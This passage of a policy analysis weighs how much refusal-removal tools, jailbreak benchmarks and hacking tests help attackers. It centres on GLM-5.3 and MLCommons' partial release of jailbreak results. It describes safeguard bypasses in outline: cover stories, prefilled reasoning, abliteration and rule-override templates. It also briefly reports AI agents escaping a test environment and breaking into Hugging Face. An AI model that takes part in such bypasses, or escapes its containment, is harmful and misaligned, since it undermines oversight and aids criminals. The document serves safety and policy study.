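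That is the number of text requests in HarmBench's test set. About a quarter of them ask for copyrighted material, and HarmBench counts an answer to one of these as a success only if it contains the protected text. Few models could recite all of it from memory, so the perfect score probably means that the model never refused, not that HarmBench's own judge would have counted every answer as a success.

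HarmBench's rules also forbid tuning an attack or defence on the test requests, and set aside 100 other behaviours for development. Nobody enforces these rules on people who upload stripped models. Zero refusals on the 320 test prompts would suggest a true refusal rate below about 1% on similar requests if the prompts were new to the model's maker, but would be much weaker evidence if the maker had used them to choose the edit.

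Suppose someone tries 200 edits, each of which gives the model a true compliance rate of 90% (these numbers are invented). On 320 prompts, chance typically moves a score by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 320), or about 1.7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 200 will reach about 95% by luck.

A familiar score, even an inflated one, helps people narrow down thousands of stripped models, since they can't try them all. It probably also gives the makers something to compete on.

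### What an attacker gets from a harness

Heretic removes a model's refusals by repeatedly editing the model and scoring the result. HarmBench can supply both the harmful requests and the automatic scoring for this cycle, so a program can repeat it hundreds of times overnight without anyone reading the answers. The defence that Mazeika and colleagues built used much the same cycle to strengthen refusals.

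An attacker could make most of this alone. Writing a few hundred harmful requests takes perhaps a day, or much less with a language model's help. Detecting refusals by searching for typical phrases, as Heretic does, takes a few lines of code, and Optuna can run the optimization loop.

A good judge was harder to make in early 2024, when Mazeika and colleagues had to fine-tune a model and check it against answers they had labelled by hand. They found no other open judge that was accurate enough. Within months, Chao and colleagues showed that Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model anyone could download, was a better judge when given suitable instructions. It agreed with human experts on 90.7% of answers, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's judge.

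HarmBench probably saves a competent attacker a few days of work. An attacker can't create a test that other people recognise alone, but that recognition matters more for advertising a stripped model than for producing one. The requests reveal little because they are questions without answers. Mazeika and colleagues also trimmed potentially harmful details from the background material.

Some requests in such a test are also for information that is easy to find. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes with Google on each of 20 requests from several collections. The researcher found answers to half of those from AdvBench, the set released with GCG, but to none of HarmBench's contextual requests. A model that complies with all of AdvBench may therefore save its user little more than some searching.

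### Why a compliant answer may be useless

HarmBench's judge checks whether a model attempted the harmful task, so an answer to a request for malware can count as a success even if the code doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule so that the score would measure a model's safeguards and not its programming ability. The score is therefore useful to a developer who is testing refusals, but it doesn't show whether a criminal would get working code.

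Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many published jailbreaks produced answers of little value. One earlier paper had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had shown the beginning of what appeared to be bomb instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

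Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and a judge that scores each answer as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If a model agrees to help but gives no usable detail, and the judge rates the answer 0 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, the answer scores 0.25. A search for refusal phrases would count the same answer as a complete success.

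To test the judges, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models. Most of the answers were obtained with jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues ran a separate comparison on 300 exchanges that experts had labelled as harmful or harmless. A false positive is a harmless answer that the judge classifies as harmful, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Judge | Average overstatement on a 0–1 scale (Souly and colleagues) | False positives (Chao and colleagues) | False negatives (Chao and colleagues) |
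|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 0.013 | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | Not tested | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| StrongREJECT's judge | 0.012 | Not tested | Not tested |

Both teams found that counting every non-refusal as a success greatly exaggerates how often jailbreaks work. Their results differ on HarmBench's judge, which showed almost no overall bias in one test but many false positives in the other. An average can hide errors that cancel out, and Chao and colleagues included 100 harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) confirms that the choice of judge can change whether a jailbreak appears to work. In its tests, StrongREJECT agreed well with human ratings on both sets of answers, and HarmBench's judge remained competitive.

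The effect on a reported score can be large. If a share t of a model's answers is really harmful, a judge with a false positive rate f and a false negative rate m will report

t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Suppose 20% of a stripped model's answers are actually harmful. With the error rates in the table, the phrase search would count 70% as harmful, HarmBench's judge 39% and Llama 3 70B 28%. The error rates would differ for another set of answers, but a maker who wants an impressive number has an obvious reason to choose the phrase search.

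Better judges also help attackers. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and most of the jailbreaks produced poor answers. But when they kept only the best answer to each request, the average score was at least 0.95 for all three models. An attacker who can't recognise a good answer needs something like StrongREJECT's judge to pick the best one.

The researchers limited this risk by choosing requests for which someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so publishing the answers would reveal little. For the same reason, even a perfect StrongREJECT score doesn't show that a model offers anything beyond a web search.

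### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. They tested this by applying the 37 jailbreaks to harmless general-knowledge questions for GPT-4o and to harmful requests for a model that didn't refuse. Both models would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce quality most.

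Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. Few people can tell whether a set of bomb instructions is correct, so they made models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on its existing refusals, and reworded school mathematics problems so that they involved bombs or drug trafficking. They defined the tax as

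jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model actually answered.

The tax, meaning the share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, reached 92%. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of school mathematics problems. Under a jailbreak called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost at most 26%, even though PAIR got past its refusals more than 99% of the time. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a method's success rate didn't predict its tax.

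PAIR had been among the best jailbreaks in StrongREJECT's tests, which used different tasks but also scored answers differently. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Those same qualities could fool an attacker who can't check the chemistry.

The jailbreak tax may be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, four of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Most of these jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and weaker models often fail to decode it.

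Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used different jailbreaks, and all of their Llama models came from one generation, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Performance still fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task the model carried out as an agent, performance fell by an average of 40%. Even so, the researchers advise developers not to rely on the tax as a safeguard.

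Someone using a stripped model doesn't need a jailbreak and so avoids this tax, but the stripping may have damaged the model. In the test by Nikolić and colleagues that comes closest to this case, models kept most of their ability after fine-tuning undid their refusals. But that fine-tuning favoured the models, because it trained them on correct answers to the same kind of question. Abliteration usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, but Young found exceptions, and a compliance score wouldn't reveal them. An attacker could detect such damage with lm-eval and add that score to the optimisation loop.

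### Testing for dangerous knowledge

A harmful request is usually safe to publish without its answer, but a test of dangerous knowledge is harder to publish because its questions and answer key may teach what it tests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, dealt with this by asking about related knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists first worked out how a model might help with an attack, then wrote questions about knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, is close to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

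A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The researchers mainly wanted a target for "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and they published a method for it with the test.

An attacker could also use WMDP, either to train a model to score higher or to check that a stripped model still has the knowledge it tests. Training on the questions would teach little, because they leave out the material that makes the knowledge dangerous. Checking is more plausible, but someone who can evaluate a weapons plan has less need of the test, and someone who can't may overestimate what a high score means. WMDP therefore seems to offer attackers little, while defenders without access to private tests can use it to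 study unlearning.

### Hacking tests as places to practise

A hacking test can give an attacker more than a list of questions, because it often includes software to practise on. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the text instantly, so these challenges are suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

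Researchers have used hacking challenges to train models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) collected 486 successful attempts by two open-weight models at 274 challenges, with at most two per challenge so that easy ones wouldn't dominate. It trained other models on these records, tested them on three public benchmarks of hacking challenges, and reports improvements over Qwen3 models of the same size. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to code-breaking challenges.

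Much of this material was public before anyone tested AI on it. One benchmark in the CTF-Dojo study takes its challenges from a website that teaches schoolchildren about security, and the others take theirs from past competitions. Benchmark makers add software that runs the challenges the same way and checks the results, much as *Claudini*'s library did for published attacks.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) combines 430 tasks from two existing benchmarks and two public collections of software flaws. For 86 of them, a program can check whether a model has produced a working attack. The researchers built these checks to measure risk, but a model developer could use the same kind of check as a reward in training.

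They also measured how much partial help is worth to an attacker, which compliance scores can't show. Security experts rated demonstrations of software flaws from 1 to 4, according to how little work remained to turn each one into a usable attack. Two models then tried to write the attack with and without the demonstration:

| Rating of the demonstration | Model | Successes without it | Successes with it |
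|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The difference between the last two columns directly measures uplift, although the samples are small. It also shows how much these models could already do without help.

It is harder to establish whether a leading developer has trained on public hacking tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise describes training that rewarded the model for finding flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*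 instead reports that the model had no dedicated cybersecurity training and acquired the skill by practising on long software projects.

None of these accounts names a public benchmark as training material. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists public benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitBench only as tests, and explains how the company restricted internet access to stop the model from cheating. But Z.ai hasn't disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't rule out that it trained the model on these benchmarks.

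Z.ai had other material to train on. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company credited the improvements to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, AI agents built some of these environments, and a separate agent checked that the tasks were solvable. A developer that can produce practice tasks this way would lose little if researchers stopped publishing theirs. Small groups, including academics who work on defence, would lose more.

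Private tests can help show whether a model has merely learned the public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on software engineering problems that CAISI had written itself and the model could not have seen in training. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6. This result doesn't settle where GLM-5.3 learned to find flaws, because it concerns an older model and a different skill.

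Few criminals would train a model on hacking challenges themselves. They are more likely to benefit when a legitimate developer does so and releases the weights, because they can download a model that already has the skills, even if they have never seen the challenges.

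## GLM-5.3 and what removal tools add to a capable model

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build working cyberattacks, and anyone can download it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that other people put modified versions online within days of the weights' release in August 2026. Removal tools added to the harm here only if these versions give attackers help they couldn't already get from the original model. Anthropic and the US government's CAISI both ran tests that help show whether they do.

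### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the safety controls needed more testing and strengthening. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's main products are closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

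Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring without using a removal tool. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights.

The delay also gave defenders a little time, much as coordinated disclosure does. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel. But two weeks is short compared with the six months administrators once took to shut attackers out of BIND. Anthropic gave defenders longer with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills that it announced in April 2026 and offered only to trusted users. Fasano,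 Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### How capable the model is

A tool that removes refusals adds little to a model that can't write a working attack. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could be due to chance.

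In a second test, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, released in June, succeeded on none. Removing the safeguards from Z.ai's best model therefore didn't help with this kind of attack in June but did by the end of August, though the removal method hadn't changed.

The attacks also took little human time or money. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

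CAISI's assessment of 17 September is compatible with Anthropic's, though it sounds more reassuring. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models, and a model four months behind in August would be roughly level with one from April. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best US result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best US result was 44.4%. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

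Other evaluators found open-weight models less capable. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, judged GLM-5.2 similar to closed models that were four to seven months older. In July, American and British government evaluators found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, never reached the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a later test by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 never finished the other ten. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which would inconvenience criminals as well as legitimate users.

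However, attackers can't use all of these models as tested. Anthropic and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, and the public can't use those versions. For most attackers, the realistic alternatives to GLM-5.3 are an older open-weight model or a closed model with its safeguards on.

### What prompting achieved and what removal added

GLM-5.3 normally refuses a plain request to attack a critical system. Anthropic's researchers tried three ways around these refusals in a simulated world, 50 times each. The first was a cover story: the user claimed to be running an authorised security exercise. The second was prefilling, in which the user wrote the opening of the model's reasoning as if the model had already decided to go ahead. The third was abliteration, which changes the model's weights.

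| Method | Runs in which GLM-5.3 complied | Average attempts needed | Reported cost of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 64% | 1.6 | None beyond writing the prompt |
| Prefilled reasoning | 92% | 1.1 | None beyond writing the prompt |
| Refusals removed | 100% | 1.0 | About $4,400, or $1,200 for an experienced team |

The marginal uplift from the removal tool is the difference between the last row and the others. It comes to 36 percentage points over the cover story but only eight over prefilling, or four runs out of 50. A gap of four runs could easily be luck. The attacker also gets to try again. If each run has a 64% chance of success, independently of the others, then three attempts with the cover story will work at least once about 95% of the time:

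1 − (1 − 0.64)³ = 0.95

Assuming that attempts are independent may overstate the attacker's chance of success, since a model that rejects a cover story once may keep rejecting it. Still, the same story got different responses in different runs, so repeating it must sometimes help.

Removal saves an attacker money only if it costs less than the refused runs it prevents. With the cover story, an attacker can expect about 0.56 refused runs (0.36/0.64) for each one that goes ahead. Suppose every refused run wastes $20.40, the cost of the Chrome attack. Then refusals cost about $11.50 per job, and an attacker would need roughly 380 jobs to recover a removal cost of $4,400, or 105 jobs to recover $1,200. With prefilling, refusals cost under $2 per job, and recovering $4,400 would take almost 2,500 jobs. Most refusals come early and waste far less than a full run, so the true break-even points are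 probably higher.

On these figures, someone who can run GLM-5.3 privately has little reason to pay for removing its safeguards. Running the model is harder, because it fills 141 files and needs data-centre hardware. Anyone who can do so can also write the start of the model's reasoning, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's API doesn't allow prefilling, so releasing GLM-5.3's weights helped attackers in this case even if the weights were left unchanged.

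Removal could add more than the table suggests. It would help an attacker who leaves agents to work unattended on many targets and so can't reword the prompt whenever one stops. As an invented example, if a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing at each of 300 steps, about a quarter of the jobs would stall. Removal also helps people who can't think of a convincing story, or whose request has no innocent version. And only the first team has to pay for removing a model's refusals, because others can download the modified copy for free.

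The edited GLM-5.3 had a compliance rate of 100% in one scenario, but it still declined some harmful requests in the refusal tests that Wright reported. Its performance on science questions didn't fall, so attackers would lose little by using it, at least on that measure.

None of the three methods worked on Claude. The cover story failed, the API blocked prefilling, and outsiders don't have the weights. Fasano and colleagues conclude that protections as weak as GLM-5.3's give criminals and hostile states considerably more hacking ability. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits from the idea that closed models are safer, and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That interest is a reason to repeat the tests elsewhere, but Anthropic's figures don't particularly support the case against removal tools, because they show that most of the problem is how easily prompting gets around the protections.

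### How much there was to strip from GLM-5.2

A tool that removes refusals adds nothing to a model that never refuses. SaferAI, a French non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused no harmful requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results.

CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but have no stated harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages.

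The difference between the two results probably comes from the stated purpose. Security testers routinely find and exploit flaws, and a model that refused to help would be useless to many honest customers. But a criminal can also leave out the purpose. Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would therefore have given an attacker almost no extra help with exploit development, though it could have helped a good deal with openly malicious questions. SaferAI's result and CAISI's could both be right if the two organisations used different requests or counted refusals differently.

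A removal tool could add more in biology, where GLM-5.2 still refused some sensitive questions. It answered such questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how useful the extra answers would be.

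CAISI also found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Removal tools avoid this loss of detail, so comparing compliance rates alone understates what they add. Anthropic's cover story may avoid it too, because the request is in plain language.

CAISI tested no stripped versions and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The bound must be close to the true level for the exploit tasks, because the model already refused none of them, but it could be far too low for malicious questions.

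### Evidence of misuse

The best-documented attacks that relied on AI used closed models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort victims, and that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used it for espionage. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites both as examples of people directing AI agents through the stages of a break-in. The spies got past Claude's refusals without a removal tool, by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

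Anthropic could document these cases because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Nobody keeps such records for a model running on an attacker's own hardware, so public reports will tend to show misuse of closed models even if criminals prefer open ones. After a break-in, investigators may find the malicious code, but they can seldom tell which model wrote it or whether that model had its safeguards removed. Prosecutions are unlikely to fill the gap, because a court needs proof that the accused broke in and doesn't usually need to know what software they used.

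In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. These agents are programs that direct a model, which can be open or closed, with or without its refusals removed. The case shows that attackers use freely available AI software, but it isn't evidence that removing refusals made the attack possible.

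There is much more evidence about supply. Volunteers publish thousands of models with their refusals removed, and the service that Mills describes rents access to them for $20 a month. At that price, 220 monthly subscriptions would cover the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals, though not the much larger cost of running the model. A business like this can make removal worthwhile when a single attacker couldn't. But we can't tell from an advertisement who the customers are, and they may mostly be the security testers and researchers the service is marketed to.

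The claim that stripped models are already increasing serious crime is mostly an inference from what they can do. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and now runs a security startup, argues that agents under an attacker's private control could transform criminal work that involves many tasks. The mechanism is plausible because criminal groups currently divide the work among specialists, such as those who break into networks and sell the access, and an agent could do several of those jobs at once.

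Saxe is nonetheless cautious in his claims about what criminals do today. He told ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, that attackers mostly rely on deceiving people and on known flaws, while defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws. He also said nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and no part of the US government tracks all the signs. He wants a new organisation to estimate the gangs' use of AI from indirect evidence and was recruiting someone to run it, so he has a stake in the claim that the data are poor.

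GLM-5.3 could still be harmful even if he is right about known flaws. The $20 Chrome attack started from a known flaw, and such attacks work on anyone who hasn't installed the update. If models make them cheaper, criminals can carry out more of the attacks they already do, as they did with the scripts that Arbaugh and colleagues studied.

### The absence of attributed attacks

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The model had been available for weeks by then, and forecasts of harm had been loud in August. The reply is that attribution is hard and slow, because victims may not discover a break-in for months, they often have reasons to keep quiet, and investigators must identify the model as well as the attacker.

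How much the lack of reported attacks tells us depends on how many attacks would normally become public. Suppose investigators publicly link 5% of serious attacks to a particular model within two months (an invented figure, and perhaps a high one). If attackers had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 attacks, it would be about 8%. Lambert's observation is therefore decent evidence against a large number of attacks, but hardly any evidence against a handful.

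That argument depends mostly on the 5% figure. If the true share were 0.5%, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no attributions in 50 attacks, so their absence would be weak evidence for either side. Better records would therefore help show which side is right. For example, security companies could report which models they find on seized machines and whether anyone had edited them.

Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 wouldn't show what removal tools contribute. An investigator would also need to know whether the attacker used a copy altered with such a tool, and whether the original model would have refused the same work. Anthropic's figures suggest that the original often wouldn't have refused.

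### Forensics at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face. Safeguards on commercial American models kept Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports.

An investigator has to paste in malicious code and ask what it does, how the intruder got in and where the intruder could go next. An attacker might ask much the same questions, so a filter that checks only the text can't tell them apart. The delay matters more than in ordinary work because the intruder may still be inside the network.

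GLM-5.2 was a reasonable substitute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had tested it and found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. A company can also run it on its own servers, which keeps passwords and other evidence away from an outside provider.

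This belongs in D, the harm that defenders avert, but it is mostly due to the open weights. CAISI had found that an unedited GLM-5.2 would carry out exploit work, so an investigator probably didn't need a copy with the refusals removed. Removal tools would have helped more if the only good open-weight model had refused as much as the closed ones. A defender could then have removed the refusals and done the work, which is the use that many makers of stripped models advertise.

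Closed-model companies could supply the same help by approving security teams before an emergency. Anthropic does this for selected defenders through its Mythos Preview programme, and Z.ai set up its own tiered access. Such programmes favour large or well-connected organisations. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, and it offered those developers free scans of their code repositories by a GLM model. A small hospital whose systems are broken into on a Saturday night is unlikely to be on any company's approved list, so it would benefit from an open-weight model if it could find the hardware or a host to run it.

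### What Hugging Face hosts and removes

In the month of the break-in, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their refusals removed. Uploaders label these models openly, so removing refusals evidently doesn't violate the site's content policy by itself.

Hugging Face does act in some cases. In October 2026 it removed a stripped model marketed for offensive use, the newsletter Transformer reported on 11 November. The advertised purpose seems to have been the deciding factor. Germany's constitutional court made a similar distinction for hacking tools in 2009.

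An uploader can get around a rule about purpose by reposting the same weights with a description that mentions research, and the model will be just as useful to a criminal. The rule does make harmful models harder to find, because sellers can't advertise the harmful use to customers who want it. It also spares researchers who need stripped models to test defences. Banning all 6,500 models would hit researchers and hobbyists first, and it would achieve little for small models, because Heretic makes deleted copies easy to replace.

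Takedowns should work better for models the size of GLM-5.3. Removing its refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours, and even a practised team would need around 600. Few people can afford that much computing to replace a deleted copy, and few sites will host 141 large files for free. Hugging Face could therefore focus on the handful of very large, very capable models whose refusals have been removed, and ignore the thousands of small ones. Attackers with enough money could still remove GLM-5.3's refusals themselves or, more cheaply, tell the original model that they were running a security exercise.

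## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and the rules for publishing attack research

MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested which kinds of prompt work best at overcoming models' refusals, and on which models. Attackers would want this information, and in October 2026 MLCommons published part of it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain why they released some of the material and withheld the rest.

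### What the benchmark measured

Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, such as violent crime, hate and weapons of mass destruction. They sent each request to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten as a jailbreak. They used twelve attacks, all from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but left one out of the analysis because their judge couldn't assess it properly. The simulated attacker had black-box access and could send only one message.

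The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the effect varied widely between models. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some of the answers.

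Plain requests about violent crime produced unsafe answers three times in 192 (1.56%), compared with 16.67% for the jailbroken versions. Role-play and ready-made templates succeeded most often, at 35.7%, followed by requests packaged in a structured format, at 32.8%. Attacks that used codes or unusual characters, changed the wording slightly or ordered the model to ignore its rules succeeded 12% to 15% of the time.

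On answers that people had already labelled, the judge passed 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the judge would have flagged 37.9% of the answers even if all of them had been safe, which is twice the figure that Maple and colleagues report. The judge was probably more accurate on the benchmark's own answers, many of which may have been plain refusals, but readers can't check this because MLCommons didn't publish the answers.

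### What MLCommons published and withheld

| | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of jailbreak types | The twelve attacks, their code and settings, and the rewritten prompts |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Results | Each model's overall grade, plus averages across all models for each type of harm and attack | Each model's results for each type of harm and attack |
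| Records | None | Prompts, answers, human labels and scores |

Auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues mention only one such review, in which a member of MLCommons checked the attack code.

Every attack came from existing work, so a determined attacker could find them all. MLCommons added selection and tuning. For each attack, the team tried the documented settings on about 15 requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. The result is a small curated library. *Claudini*'s experiments suggest that such a library can help an attacker a good deal even when its contents are already public.

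The withheld results are less useful to an attacker, because anyone can download the eight models, and the 264 requests came from a public practice set of about 12,000. An attacker can find out which model answers questions about weapons most readily by testing them.

### Judging a release by its worst realistic harm

Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible. They also judged each decision by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the harm they would typically expect.

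The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing some attack code would save defenders $2 million. There is a 99% chance that attackers use it to do $100,000 of extra harm, and a 1% chance that they do $50 million. The expected harm is 0.99 × $0.1 million + 0.01 × $50 million, or about $0.6 million, so publishing has an expected net benefit of about $1.4 million. Someone who considers only the worst case, a net loss of $48 million, would keep the code private.

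Because publication can't be undone and withheld code can still be released later, even someone who goes by averages has a reason to be cautious. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the catastrophic case is real, and would reduce defenders' benefit by 10%. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × ($1.8 million − $0.1 million), or about $1.7 million, which is more than publishing at once is worth. Waiting loses this advantage if nobody learns anything during the year.

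Almost any publication could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, so a lot depends on what counts as realistic. For each type of harm, Maple and colleagues considered how severe and widespread it could be, whether it was reversible, whether the content has a lawful use and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. That question is the closest to marginal uplift, because a better prompt does little to help a poisoner who can't make the poison.

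Maple and colleagues think a lack of specialised knowledge is what keeps people from developing weapons of mass destruction, and they expect never to publish individual models' results on this category. Some specialists who criticised the MegaSyn exercise would disagree, because they saw manufacturing as the main obstacle.

MLCommons considered the same questions for child sexual exploitation but made a different plan. It expects to publish results for individual models in a later version, even though the content has no lawful use, which seems a strong reason for secrecy. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that these results would help organisations that respond to abuse.

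MLCommons hasn't yet published each model's results for the 11 types of harm because they aren't accurate enough. A member organisation suggested that figures this sensitive should come with margins of error, and MLCommons can't calculate proper ones while its judge makes so many mistakes. The samples are also small. Each model received only 24 plain requests per type of harm, so one more unsafe answer would raise its rate by about four percentage points. This inaccuracy is MLCommons's most convincing reason for withholding the results, and it would apply even if no attacker read the study.

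### Tests that developers can train on

MLCommons also wanted to keep developers from training on the test. Developers who had the exact prompts could train a model to refuse them, which would raise its score without making it much safer. If they knew which models made up the judge, they could also tune their own model's answers to get higher scores from it. Maple and colleagues cite the BenchRisk study, which found that most public benchmarks stay useful for almost no time, for reasons like these.

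MLCommons began with open-weight models partly because testing a closed model would reveal the private prompts to its developer. Other benchmark makers take milder precautions. According to Maple and colleagues, one team regenerates its prompts, and another restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions.

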